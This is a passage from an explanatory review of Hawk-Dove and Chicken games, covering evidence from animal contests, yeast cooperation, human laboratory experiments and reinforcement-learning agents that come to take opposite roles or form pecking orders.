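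If ownership were just an arbitrary label, the opposite convention, in which intruders win, should be about as common. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which intruders systematically displace owners: the goldeye, a fish studied in captivity, and the Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas*. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) describes how a disturbed spider may enter another's hiding place, and the owner leaves to find a new one instead of attacking. The owner may then displace a third spider, and so on until one finds an empty hiding place.

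### Spiders that compare their weights

Differences that affect fighting ability settle contests more clearly. Funnel-web spiders fight over webs, and early in a contest they vibrate the web, which reveals any difference in weight. The lighter spider then retreats. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) reports that gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back could turn it into a winner. He doesn't say how many contests this involved.

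The lead made the spider heavier but no stronger, so its rival must have been responding to apparent weight. This kind of evidence identifies a conditional strategy, because a rival that chose at random, or was a Dove for life, would not have responded to the added weight.

In *Payoffs and strategies in territorial contests*, Hammerstein and Riechert (1988) tested the theory with payoffs estimated from field data. They studied two populations of the desert spider *Agelenopsis aperta*, one in harsh grassland and the other in a more favourable habitat beside water. For each population, they estimated how many eggs a spider could expect to lay in future if it withdrew, displayed or escalated. A spider could base its choice on its weight relative to its opponent's and on the quality of the web site.

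In the grassland, the calculated ESS was for the heavier spider to win, or for the owner to win if the two were close in weight. The spiders' behaviour closely matched this. Beside water, the model predicted that an intruder about as heavy as the owner would withdraw. Many did, but displays and threats, which the model had not predicted, were also common.

Hammerstein and Riechert suggested that interbreeding with spiders from surrounding habitats was preventing the waterside population from adapting fully. This population also seems poorly adapted in its territory size and diet, which fits their explanation. But the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour is not evidence for the explanation, because they proposed it to account for that mismatch.

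In the grassland, ownership breaks ties. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model of contests judged by size, animals randomised only against opponents that seemed equal. If such opponents can see which of them is the owner, they don't need to randomise.

The stronger animal can also win without either contestant assessing the other. In contests between male damselflies, the one with less fat gave up more than 90 per cent of the time. But a damselfly can't see its opponent's fat. If the males were judging which was stronger, contests between evenly matched males should have lasted longer, but they were not clearly longer. In an alternative model described in American Scientist, each male gives up after using a fixed proportion of its own fat, so the leaner male always leaves first.

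A larger set of contests was inconclusive. In those that lasted more than 500 seconds, the difference in fat between the two males explained 14 per cent of the variation in contest length, while the loser's remaining fat explained 29 per cent. The second figure supports the alternative model, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

The damselflies also show why conditional strategies are hard to rule out. An observer who couldn't measure fat would see males persist for very different lengths of time, much as in the war of attrition, where each animal chooses its limit at random. In the alternative model, however, all males follow the same non-random rule and persist for different times only because their fat reserves differ.

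### Yeast that share sugar

Microbes allow a more direct test of the rare-type advantage, because experimenters can choose the starting proportions and follow many generations. Baker's yeast grows best on simple sugars, but it can also live on sucrose by making an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into simple sugars. Making the enzyme takes energy, and the splitting happens near the cell wall, so a cell captures only about 1 per cent of the simple sugar it produces, while the rest drifts away and feeds its neighbours. The biophysicist Jeff Gore and colleagues created "cheaters" that don't make the enzyme but can use the sugar others release. Allen and Nowak describe the experiment in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*.

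Under most conditions, the proportions of producers and cheaters converged on an equilibrium in which both survived. Biologists call this kind of interaction a snowdrift game, after two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The game has the same structure as Chicken, and the shoveller corresponds to the Dove.

The captured 1 per cent can make producers do better when they are rare, but only if extra sugar helps a hungry cell more than a well-fed one. Suppose, for example, that a cell's growth is ten times the square root of the sugar it gets. When every cell is a producer, 100 units of sugar are available, and making the enzyme reduces growth by 1.

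| Producers in the population | Growth of a producer | Growth of a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| 25% | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 80% | 88.6 | 89.0 |

When producers are scarce, there is little sugar in the surroundings, and the one extra unit a producer keeps for itself increases its growth by more than making the enzyme reduces it. As producers become more common, the extra unit adds less growth, until it no longer makes up for the burden of making the enzyme. The population settles at about 25 per cent producers. If growth rose in direct proportion to sugar, the extra unit would add the same growth however many producers there were, so either producers or cheaters would always do better and there would be no stable mixture.

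The cheaters in this experiment are fixed types, because they cannot make the enzyme. Ordinary yeast cells follow a conditional strategy. Glucose in their surroundings suppresses their production of the enzyme, so they make less when others have already supplied the sugar. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, note that fixed types also exist in the wild, where some yeast strains make the enzyme and others do not. They also found that a population can do best with some cheaters in it. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, every increase in the share of Hawks lowers the average payoff.

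A mixture that is stable in one environment may not survive a sudden change. In a later experiment, Sanchez and Gore diluted yeast populations into much harsher conditions. All the producer-only populations survived, but only one of six mixed populations did, according to Technology Networks, a science news site.

Cell density can matter as much as the proportions of each type. In another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, some cells form clusters that settle quickly. Single cells grow faster and can attach to these clusters without forming their own. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* reports that single cells benefit from attaching at high density. At low density they seldom meet a cluster, which limits their persistence despite their faster growth. The basic Hawk-Dove game omits this effect because it assumes that every animal always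 finds an opponent.

### Inherited types and the advantage of being rare

The Gouldian finch, an Australian songbird, seems to have lifelong types much like Hawks and Doves. Its head is usually either black or red, and *Genetics and evidence for balancing selection of a sex-linked colour polymorphism* reports that a single location on a sex chromosome determines which. The red variant is dominant, so one copy is enough to make the head red, but it is less common than the black variant. In many animals red signals aggression and makes others keep their distance, as *Gouldian finches are followers with black-headed females taking the lead* notes. The same study describes ruffs, wading birds with three types of male. One type holds territories, another stays near the territory holders, and the third looks like a female and mates by stealth.

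The finches' DNA shows signs of balancing selection, which is any selection that keeps several variants in a population. An advantage to rare types may be the cause, but balancing selection could also arise if, for example, birds that inherit two different variants are healthier, or each colour does better in different surroundings. To show that rarity itself is the advantage, experimenters have to change how common each type is, or at least test the other explanations.

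Fitzpatrick, Shook and Izally (2009), in *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders*, put out model salamanders containing food, some with a stripe down the back and some without, and varied which form was more common. Wild birds concentrated on the more common form, so the rarer form survived better. This is clear evidence of a rare-type advantage, but the advantage comes from how predators search. The experiment did not test whether aggressive animals do better when they are rare.

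Brisson's complaint that biologists invoke negative frequency dependence too readily still applies to much of the evidence. Christie and McNickle think it may be ubiquitous but acknowledge that it is hard to identify. Some recent genetic studies are more careful. *Shifting Balancing Selection Underlies an Inversion Cline in Eurasian Blackcap* examines a stretch of chromosome that runs in opposite directions in different birds. It compares three explanations: negative frequency dependence, an advantage for birds that carry both versions, and no selection. The analysis favours negative frequency dependence and finds similar shifts in several separate island populations.

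Negative frequency dependence may also act on variants with no visible effect on behaviour. Kurbalija Novičić, Sayadi and colleagues (2020) found in *Negative frequency dependent selection contributes to the maintenance of a global polymorphism* that it helps preserve different versions of fruit flies' mitochondrial DNA, the small set of genes in a cell's energy-producing structures.

### The missing test of V/C

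None of these studies tests the prediction that animals play Hawk in exactly V/C of their contests. A closer test of a mixed equilibrium comes from the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female can dig a burrow or enter an existing one, which saves work but risks a fight if the burrow has an owner. In theory the wasps should do some of each. A model of this choice fitted one population but not another, which was apparently not at an ESS, according to Riechert and Hammerstein (1983), in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*. (They decided the order of their names by playing one round of Chicken.)

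They also describe a natural version of the two birds and two bushes. Male dung flies look for mates on cowpats, and females are more likely to visit the fresher ones. Geoff Parker found that the males spread over fresh and older pats in proportions that would give them equal success. Mallards distribute themselves over feeding patches in a similar way. But these animals don't have to randomise or be fixed types, because each can keep moving until no other place offers more.

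Hammerstein and Riechert came closer than most to an exact test, because they estimated payoffs from field data and compared the calculated ESS with the spiders' behavior. Without such estimates, a failed prediction is weak evidence against the theory, because researchers can conclude instead that the population has not reached equilibrium or that they chose the wrong game. An article in American Scientist recommends the second conclusion, assuming that animals are at some ESS and changing the model until it fits.

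The evidence that visible cues settle contests is much stronger. Weight settles them in spiders, and owners usually win in a wide range of species, although few if any of these cues are arbitrary. The use of cues also makes the exact mixture hard to test. To check whether Hawks make up V/C of a population, researchers would need to measure the prize and the injury in numbers of offspring, and to find opponents that see no difference between themselves. Even a difference that each animal can see only in itself may change the share of Hawks. In the example at the start of this section, where larger animals always win, that share is 17 per cent instead of 40, although V and C are the same.

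## Experiments with people: one group or two, 1966 to 2025

Experiments with people can avoid the problems that make V/C hard to test in animals. Experimenters set the value of the resource and the harm from a fight in money, and they can hide anything that would let players tell one another apart. They can also have the same people play first as one group and then as two, to see whether a single group mixes Hawk and Dove while two groups split, with one playing Hawk and the other Dove.

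Laboratory work on Chicken goes back at least to Rapoport and Chammah's *The Game of Chicken* (1966), but clear evidence of the split came much later. In 1996 the economist Daniel Friedman published an experiment in which people played Hawk-Dove for 10 to 16 rounds. Single groups came within two players of the predicted mixture in almost seven cases out of eight. Pairs of groups stayed near the mixture in 81 per cent of cases and came within one player of a complete split in only 14 per cent. One possible reason is that the theory describes gradual change over a long time, whereas these players had a few rounds and all chose at the same moment.

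### Two minutes of continuous play

For *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Friedman replaced the rounds with continuous play. They recruited 94 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for eight sessions. They set V at 12 and C at 18, and added 3 to every payoff so that nobody could lose money:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
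| Dove | 3 | 9 |

The predicted mixture is V/C, or two thirds Hawk. Each period lasted 120 seconds. The software gave every player a random starting action, and players could then switch between two buttons labelled A and B as often as they liked. At each moment they earned their average payoff against all current opponents.

Most sessions had 12 players. Each player's opponents were the other 11 in one-group periods and only the six players in the other half in two-group periods. Every session had ten periods of each kind, and half the sessions began with two groups. The instructions described both arrangements, but players never learned which was in use or which half they belonged to, so they could not deliberately act as a team.

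The table compares the predictions with estimates of play at the end of the two minutes. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same.

| | One group: predicted | One group: observed | Two groups: predicted | Two groups: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk play overall | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Difference in Hawk play between the halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
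| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Even in one-group periods, the two halves of six players should differ by about 21 points by chance. That difference stayed roughly constant over the two minutes. In two-group periods, the halves moved steadily apart until time ran out. On average, about one player in the more hawkish half was still playing Dove, and one or two in the other half were still playing Hawk. The same people showed both patterns, whichever arrangement came first.

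The Hawk half came closer to the prediction, probably because its members would lose more by switching. In a complete split, a Hawk's payoff drops from 15 to 9 if it switches, while a Dove's drops only from 3 to 0.

The replicator equation predicts that the half starting with more Hawks will become the Hawk half, however small its lead. The random starting actions tested this. Some starts put one half above two thirds Hawk and the other below. The halves then returned to their roles from the end of the previous period in 17 of 19 cases when the start matched those roles, but in only 9 of 20 when it reversed them. When both halves started on the same side of two thirds, the old roles returned in 16 of 19 cases, and which half had the lead made no detectable difference. A large random lead could therefore reverse the roles, but a small one could not overcome the groups' history. That history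 may have mattered because players remembered the last period or because one half contained more aggressive people.

Within a single group, Oprea and colleagues found more support for fixed types than for randomising. Many players specialised in one action, although all had the same payoffs. At any moment only about 60 per cent were using the action that paid more, but the others had little reason to switch, because Hawk and Dove paid almost the same.

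Play also departed from the theory in two-group periods, where Hawk play jumped at the start, often above two thirds, and began to fall only after 10 or 15 seconds. The jump was largest in later periods, when players had been through several splits. Some increase is expected, because both halves start at about 50 per cent Hawk. Oprea and colleagues suspect that the rest reflects brief vendettas over which half will have to yield.

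### How much contact makes two groups split

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, tested cases between these two extremes, where people play partly against their own group and partly against another. They used the Santa Cruz payoffs with 144 participants in Düsseldorf, in six sessions of two groups of 12. A share k of each player's payoff came from playing against the other group and the rest from playing against their own. Players had to use the same action against both. Each session went through six values of k, for 210 seconds each, in an order that differed between sessions, and the software reshuffled the groups every time.

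As in the standing example, both groups should mix Hawk and Dove when k is below one half. But because V/C is two thirds here, a complete split requires k to be above two thirds. At k = 0.6, one group should be all Hawk and the other one sixth Hawk, a difference of 83 percentage points. The observed differences are from the last minute of play.

| Weight of the other group (k) | Predicted difference in Hawk play | Observed difference |
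|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 points | 0 to 13 points in every session |
| 0.6 | 83 points | 31, 37 and 65 points in three sessions, about 15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 100 points | 70 to 95 points in five sessions, 45 in the other |
| 1 | 100 points | 93 points on average |

Behaviour changed from mixing to specialising somewhere between k = 0.4 and k = 0.8, as predicted, but the turning point varied between sessions. At k = 0.6, half the sessions had clearly begun to split and the other half still looked like a single mixed population. The experiment tested no other values in this range, so it can't locate the turning point more exactly. It does show that moderate contact with another group is not enough to make people specialise by group.

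Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) tested 48 variants of such games and again found that the theory was largely right. Play ended further from the predicted state when the eigenvalues there were smaller, which means that the equations pull a population back more slowly. This helps to explain the poor fit at k = 0.6. The formulas in the 2016 paper give a slowest rate of return of 3 at k = 1, 1.2 at k = 0.8 and only 0.5 at k = 0.6. There are exceptions, such as k = 0.4, where the rate is just 0.4 but the groups did not drift apart.

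The Düsseldorf players also chose Hawk less often than predicted when they mixed. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game*, attribute this to noise: people usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes. When exactly two thirds of a group play Hawk, both actions pay the same, so a noisy player would choose each about half the time. The share of Hawks therefore falls until Hawk pays enough more than Dove to attract a majority. If this is right, noise should raise the share of Hawks when V/C is below one half, as in the standing example. But the Santa Cruz students did not play Hawk less often than predicted, so this kind of noise may depend on the players or the display.

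Noise would also leave a few Hawks in the Dove group after a split. But Benndorf and colleagues had suggested that some players deliberately played Hawk because they saw their group heading for the low payoff and wanted to push the other group into yielding. In some sessions at k = 0.8, the groups swapped roles several times. These players could see how many people in each group were playing Hawk, so they had the information they needed to resist.

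### A signal that tells players who should yield

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) gave players of Chicken private recommendations, much like Aumann's traffic light. The 192 participants at the University of Pittsburgh played 40 rounds against changing opponents, with recommendations in 20 of the rounds. Two Hawks earned 0 each and two Doves earned 7 each. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 9 and the Dove 3. If players randomise independently, in equilibrium they play Hawk 40 per cent of the time and earn 5.4 on average.

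Without recommendations, play came close to this, and two Hawks met in 16 per cent of encounters, as predicted. With recommendations, all players knew the odds of each combination of recommendations but saw only their own, and the experimenters stressed that following it was optional. Each session used one of four signals.

| What the signal recommends to the pair | Average payoff if all obey | "Hawk" obeyed | "Dove" obeyed | Both players obeyed |
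|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one Hawk and one Dove | 6 | 57% | 78% | 45% |
| One of each (two thirds of the time) or two Doves | 6.33 | 74% | 73% | 53% |
| One of each (80%) or two Hawks | 4.8 | 48% | 63% | 27% |
| One of each (20%) or two Doves | 6.8 | 51% | 61% | 38% |

A player who ignored the signal and randomised would still match a Hawk signal 40 per cent of the time and a Dove signal 60 per cent. The first two signals clearly raised obedience above these levels, but it was far from complete. With the simplest signal, encounters between one Hawk and one Dove rose from 50 to 57 per cent of all encounters, and those between two Hawks fell from 16 to 11 per cent. Average payoffs rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance.

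Players earned more by obeying the simplest signal, even though many others disobeyed. When a player was told to play Hawk, the opponent played Dove 78 per cent of the time, so Hawk earned about 7.0 on average and Dove 6.1. When a player was told to play Dove, Dove earned about 4.7 and Hawk 3.9. In an earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma (2007), people followed recommendations about 80 per cent of the time, and more often when their opponent was a program that always obeyed. People therefore seem to disobey partly because they doubt that the other player will obey.

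The last two signals failed for different reasons. The one that mostly recommended that both players play Dove is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play Dove could expect 8 from playing Hawk instead and about 6.6 from obeying. Players learned to ignore it, which suggests they were not simply trying to please the experimenters.

The signal that sometimes told both players to play Hawk is a correlated equilibrium, but only by a small margin. If everyone else obeys, a player told to play Hawk earns an average of 6 by obeying and 5.67 by playing Dove instead. In the experiment, enough players disobeyed to erase this advantage. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people follow a signal only if it is an equilibrium and makes them better off than they would be without it. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the odds in the two failed signals were harder to work out.

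### Pairs that find their own roles

Two people who meet repeatedly may not need a signal, because they can use their shared history. In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) kept each pair together for 50 rounds of Chicken at a time. Two Hawks earned 100 each and two Doves earned 500 each. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 600 and the Dove 200.

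Some players knew neither the payoff table nor what their partner was doing. They saw only their own record and how much they would have earned by pressing each button. In the last 30 rounds, these pairs had one Hawk and one Dove 85 per cent of the time, and most pairs settled into lasting, unequal roles. The display helps explain this, because when both play Dove, each player sees that Hawk would have earned 600 instead of 500 and is tempted to switch. When one plays Hawk and the other Dove, neither sees that the other button would have earned more.

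Other players saw the average that each button had earned them so far. Two players who were both choosing Dove had less reason to switch, because the display did not show what Hawk would now earn against a Dove. These pairs took opposite roles only 49 per cent of the time and both played Dove 39 per cent of the time.

A third set of pairs saw their own payoff table, their partner's actions and earnings, and what they would have earned by pressing the other button. They took opposite roles 26 per cent of the time and both played Dove 58 per cent of the time. With more information, many pairs reached the fairer outcome of two Doves, even though either player could have earned more in any single round by playing Hawk. But this game rewards cooperation more than Hawk-Dove does, because two Doves earned 1,000 between them and a Hawk and a Dove only 800, whereas in Hawk-Dove the two totals are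 equal.

### Small stakes, short sessions and different people

The Santa Cruz students earned $17 on average for about 75 minutes, including $5 for turning up. A fight only stopped their earnings for a moment, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would accept the role of Dove if it meant losing a home or a job. Two minutes may also be too short to see the final outcome. Oprea and colleagues ask whether vendettas would last longer in small groups or among players who think of the other group as rivals.

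The continuous-time experiments also gave players unusually good information, because at each moment they earned their average payoff against all opponents. Arigapudi and Heller derived a condition for people who judge actions by a few trials. With the Santa Cruz payoffs, it implies that a split would disappear if newcomers tried each action twice, but not if they tried each three times. The experiments did not test this, since no player had to rely on so few encounters. In Friedman's 1996 experiment, play settled more clearly when people earned the average against everyone than when they met one random opponent at a time.

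Real groups may also differ in strength. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq argue that inequality between two groups competing for a resource need not make coordination harder, partly because the weaker group loses less in a clash.

Players with equal payoffs can still differ in temperament. Some people are more patient, more stubborn or more willing to give up money to avoid being the loser. When one member of a pair becomes the Hawk, these experiments cannot fully separate the effect of chance in the first few rounds from the effect of temperament.

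## Learning algorithms that start alike and end in different roles, 1997 to 2024

Two people playing Chicken may already differ in temperament, but a researcher can give two computer programs the same code, payoffs and starting behaviour. Any later difference between the programs must then come from what happened while they learned.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In a one-move game such as Hawk-Dove, with nothing to observe beforehand, the policy is a probability of playing Hawk. The program also has to explore, which means sometimes trying an action that currently looks worse, so that it can find out if it has misjudged that action.

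### From rewards to the replicator equation

Cross learning, a rule from 1973, is one of the simplest learning rules. Let p be the probability of playing Hawk, with all rewards between 0 and 1. If the learner plays Hawk and receives a reward r, p rises by a fraction r of its distance from 1. If it plays Dove and receives r, p falls by a fraction r of its current value.

In the running example, with V = 4 and C = 10, payoffs run from −3 to 4. We can fit them to this rule by adding 3 and dividing by 7. A Hawk then gets 1 against a Dove and 0 against a Hawk, while a Dove gets 5/7 against a Dove and 3/7 against a Hawk.

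No reward is negative, so even a poor action becomes more likely after the learner tries it. The better action still gains on average, because its rewards push harder. Let R_H and R_D be the average rewards for Hawk and Dove. The learner plays Hawk with probability p, which raises p by (1 − p)R_H on average, and it plays Dove with probability 1 − p, which lowers p by pR_D. The expected change is therefore

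p(1 − p)R_H − (1 − p)pR_D = p(1 − p)(R_H − R_D).

This is the replicator equation, with one learner's probability of playing Hawk in place of the share of Hawks in a population. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) gives conditions under which the match becomes exact. The main one is that the learner changes its policy in very small steps, so that luck averages out over many contests before the policy has moved far. With full-sized steps, a single reward of 1 would make the learner repeat the rewarded action forever.

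Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) checked the result by simulation in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*. Pairs of Cross learners played three standard games, though not Hawk-Dove, with each learning step reduced to a thousandth of its full size. The learners' policies followed the paths predicted by the replicator equations.

### Two learners as two populations

Each of two learners plays only against the other, so its reward for playing Hawk depends on how often the other plays Hawk. The pair therefore follows the same equations as two groups that meet only each other. In these equations, the equilibrium where both play Hawk with probability V/C is a saddle point, so a small difference between the learners grows until one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove.

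If both learners start with the same probability of playing Hawk, the average equations keep them equal and take them to the 40 per cent mixture. Actual learners leave that path as soon as they act differently. Suppose that both start at 40 per cent and that each step is a hundredth of its full size. In the first contest one plays Hawk and the other Dove. The Hawk's probability rises to 40.6 per cent and the Dove's falls to 39.8 per cent. Later contests may reverse this small lead, but eventually one learner gets far enough ahead for the incentives to push the two into different roles.

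Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, proved a version of this for any number of players. In their game, each player either enters a market or stays out, and the reward for entering falls as more players enter. With two players and room for one, it resembles Hawk-Dove. Their learners add each reward to a running total for the action that earned it, and choose each action with probability proportional to its total. Except for special values of the market's capacity, these learners end up in fixed roles with probability one, some always entering and the rest always staying out. Duffy and Hopkins showed that the replicator equations for this game always lead to a resting point, that every equilibrium in which anyone randomises is a saddle, and that randomness in learning prevents the players from staying on a path into a saddle.

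"With probability one" describes what happens given unlimited time. As the totals grow, each new reward changes the odds less, so learning slows. Learners can also spend a long time near a mixed equilibrium before moving away from it.

Duffy and Hopkins tested whether the prediction holds within an hour by having nine groups of six students play 100 rounds. Staying out always paid $8. Entering paid $8.20 if two players entered and $6.20 if three did, so in a pure equilibrium two players always enter and four never do. In three groups, players saw only their own payoffs. In another three, they also knew the payoff rule and the number of entrants, and in the last three they could see what each player had done. Two of these last three groups settled into fixed roles, one for the final 46 rounds and the other for the final 15. The other seven groups did not come as close to fixed roles.

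This result supports the prediction of fixed roles but is evidence against the learning rules as a description of people. Neither rule that Duffy and Hopkins analysed uses information about which player made which choice, so neither can explain why that information helped. A player who can see that the same two people keep entering has a good reason to stay out.

The same sorting appears in very large groups of learners. Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026) derived an equation for how the distribution of learners' tendencies to enter a market changes, in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*. The average number of entrants approaches the market's capacity, while individual tendencies move towards the extremes.

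### How exploration can keep two learners alike

Some learners never stop exploring, and enough exploration can prevent the split. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the learner keeps an estimate Q of the reward for each action and moves it a little towards each new reward. A common way to choose between the actions is the Boltzmann rule, which sets the odds of playing Hawk rather than Dove at

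e^((Q_H − Q_D)/T).

T is called the temperature. If Hawk's estimate is 1 higher than Dove's, the learner plays Hawk almost always at T = 0.1, 73 per cent of the time at T = 1, and 52 per cent of the time at T = 10.

Suppose that two Q-learners play Hawk with probabilities x and y, and let u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) be the logarithms of their odds. Against an opponent that plays Hawk with probability y, Hawk's true advantage over Dove is (V − Cy)/2. As the estimates move towards the true averages, the log-odds follow the equations

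- du/dt = (V − Cy)/(2T) − u
- dv/dt = (V − Cx)/(2T) − v.

The calculation is simplest with V = 5 and C = 10. The even mix, x = y = 1/2, is then a resting point at every temperature, because Hawk and Dove earn the same and both log-odds are zero. Close to the even mix, a small change in the log-odds changes the probability by a quarter as much, so y is about 1/2 + v/4 and x about 1/2 + u/4. The equations become

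- du/dt = −u − 5v/(4T)
- dv/dt = −v − 5u/(4T).

Subtracting one from the other gives the rate at which the difference between the learners changes:

d(u − v)/dt = (5/(4T) − 1)(u − v).

The term 5/(4T) comes from the incentives, since each learner does better by yielding when the other becomes more hawkish. The −1 comes from exploration, which pulls both learners back towards even odds. The difference between the learners shrinks if T is above 1.25 and grows if T is below 1.25.

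The general analysis in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) gives the same threshold. For a symmetric resting point in Hawk-Dove, their formula for the eigenvalues becomes −1 ± Cx(1 − x)/(2T), which is −1 ± 5/(4T) here. They also prove that two such learners cannot cycle forever as long as both explore. Above the threshold, the even mix is the only resting point, so the learners reach it from any start.

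Solving the full equations below the threshold shows how far apart the learners settle.

| Temperature | More hawkish learner plays Hawk | Less hawkish learner plays Hawk | Contests that become fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 67% | 33% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 86% | 14% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.7% |

The roles separate gradually as the temperature falls. Kianercy and Galstyan found that this is typical of anti-coordination games where both players have the same payoffs. When the players' payoffs differ, a new resting point usually appears suddenly, some distance from the old one.

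In the running example, with V = 4, exploration also moves the shared mix from 40 per cent Hawk towards 50. The split begins at a temperature of about 1.24, where the mix is 45 per cent Hawk. Economists use the same equation to model people who usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes, and researchers used it to explain the shortage of Hawks among the Düsseldorf players.

Whether a temperature is high depends on the payoffs, because the threshold doubles when V and C both double. At the same temperature, two identical learners can therefore play Hawk and Dove with the same probabilities when the payoffs are small and take opposite roles when the payoffs are large.

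The equations assume that a learner updates its estimates for both actions equally fast. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimates for rarely tried actions stay out of date for longer. Bloembergen and colleagues point out that this can make its behaviour differ from the predictions. They describe a variant that corrects the problem by updating the estimates for rarer actions in larger steps.

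### Pecking orders among six learners

With more than two learners, each can take different roles towards different opponents. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 separate populations of six agents on Chicken. In each episode, the six agents were paired at random, and each received only its opponent's ID number. Each agent had its own neural network, trained with a standard method on only that agent's rewards. The payoffs were as follows.

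| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Dove | −2 | 0 |

In the sample populations that Rachum and colleagues examined closely, every pair settled into a relationship in which one agent nearly always played Hawk and the other nearly always played Dove. Together these relationships form a pecking order. Each population kept firmly to its order, but a different one could just as well have formed. Six agents make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible orders. The 300 populations produced 248 different ones, and none appeared more than three times.

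Only 17 of the 248 orders contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The rest were straight rankings from top to bottom. If each pair had settled its roles independently, only about 2 per cent of orders would be straight rankings, because these make up 720 of the 32,768 possible orders. A likely reason is that an agent uses one network for all its opponents. If it learns to play Hawk against one of them, the same change makes it somewhat more likely to play Hawk against the others.

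The choice among the straight rankings looks random. If each of the 17 cyclic orders appeared once, the other 283 populations ended in one of the 720 possible straight rankings. If all 720 were equally likely, we would expect about 234 different rankings among those populations, and there were 231.

An agent that dominates two of its five opponents follows a nearly fixed rule, as a Bourgeois animal does, and plays Hawk in about 40 per cent of its contests. The mixed equilibrium for these payoffs is 5/13, or 38 per cent, so the agent can seem to be randomising at the equilibrium rate.

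Rachum and colleagues tested whether the agents needed to recognise one another. They replaced the number identifying the opponent with a random one in anywhere from none to all of the episodes, and trained ten populations at each of 11 levels. The less accurately agents could identify their opponents, the less the two agents in a pair differed in aggression. This is good evidence that recognition causes the pecking order, because nothing else changed between the levels.

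In theory, agents that cannot recognise one another could still behave differently. With these payoffs, two agents that always play Hawk and four that always play Dove are in equilibrium. But the Doves have only a weak incentive to stay in role, since each averages −0.8 and would average −1 if it switched to Hawk. The group also does poorly, averaging 0.13 per member compared with 1.5 in a complete pecking order, because the two Hawks fight whenever they meet and the Doves gain nothing from one another.

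A pecking order can outlast most of the agents that formed it. Rachum and colleagues placed some trained agents in new populations with untrained ones. With two trained agents and four new ones, the new agents' relationships with one another matched those of the agents they had replaced in a median of 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The trained agents could pass on the order because they responded to the newcomers' numbers. They played Hawk against any newcomer whose number had belonged to a subordinate, and a newcomer that fought back lost 10. They gave way to any newcomer whose number had belonged to a superior. The newcomers probably applied what they learned from this treatment to their contests with one another.

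In populations of 12 agents, as in groups of 12 male mice, cycles were least likely to involve the top and bottom ranks. This similarity is weaker evidence because Rachum and colleagues chose the learning rate for the comparison to make the agents as similar to the mice as possible. In early trials with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another, so stable roles depend partly on slow learning.

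### One policy for every agent

Engineers often train a team of similar agents with one shared policy network instead of a separate network for each agent. This makes training faster because every agent's experience improves the same network. But the agents cannot learn different policies, because each update changes all of them in the same way. If they also receive the same observations and have no distinguishing labels, they must all play Hawk with the same probability.

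Let q be that probability, with the payoffs from the pecking-order experiment. An agent that plays Hawk averages −10q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 15q, and one that plays Dove averages −2q. These are equal at q = 5/13, the equilibrium mix. The average payoff to each agent is

q(5 − 15q) + (1 − q)(−2q) = 3q − 13q²,

which is highest at q = 3/26. Two agents in opposite roles earn 5 and −2, an average of 1.5.

| Outcome | Chance that each agent plays Hawk | Contests with two Hawks | Average payoff |
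|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 5/13 (38%) | 15% | −0.77 |
| Best shared mix | 3/26 (12%) | 1.3% | 0.17 |
| Opposite roles | 100% for one, 0% for the other | 0% | 1.5 |

At the equilibrium mix, the agents earn less than the zero they would get if both always played Dove. With the best mix they could share, they earn only about a ninth of what they would in opposite roles. At that mix, both play Dove in 78 per cent of contests, because making one Hawk more likely also makes two Hawks more likely.

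Training can lead to either of the shared mixes, depending on what it rewards. Training on each agent's own reward, with its opponent treated as fixed, raises q as long as Hawk earns more than Dove, and stops at 5/13. Training on the agents' total reward also takes into account the harm that a Hawk does to its opponent, and stops at 3/26. At that mix a Hawk averages 3.27 and a Dove −0.23, so selfish agents that were free to change would not stay there.

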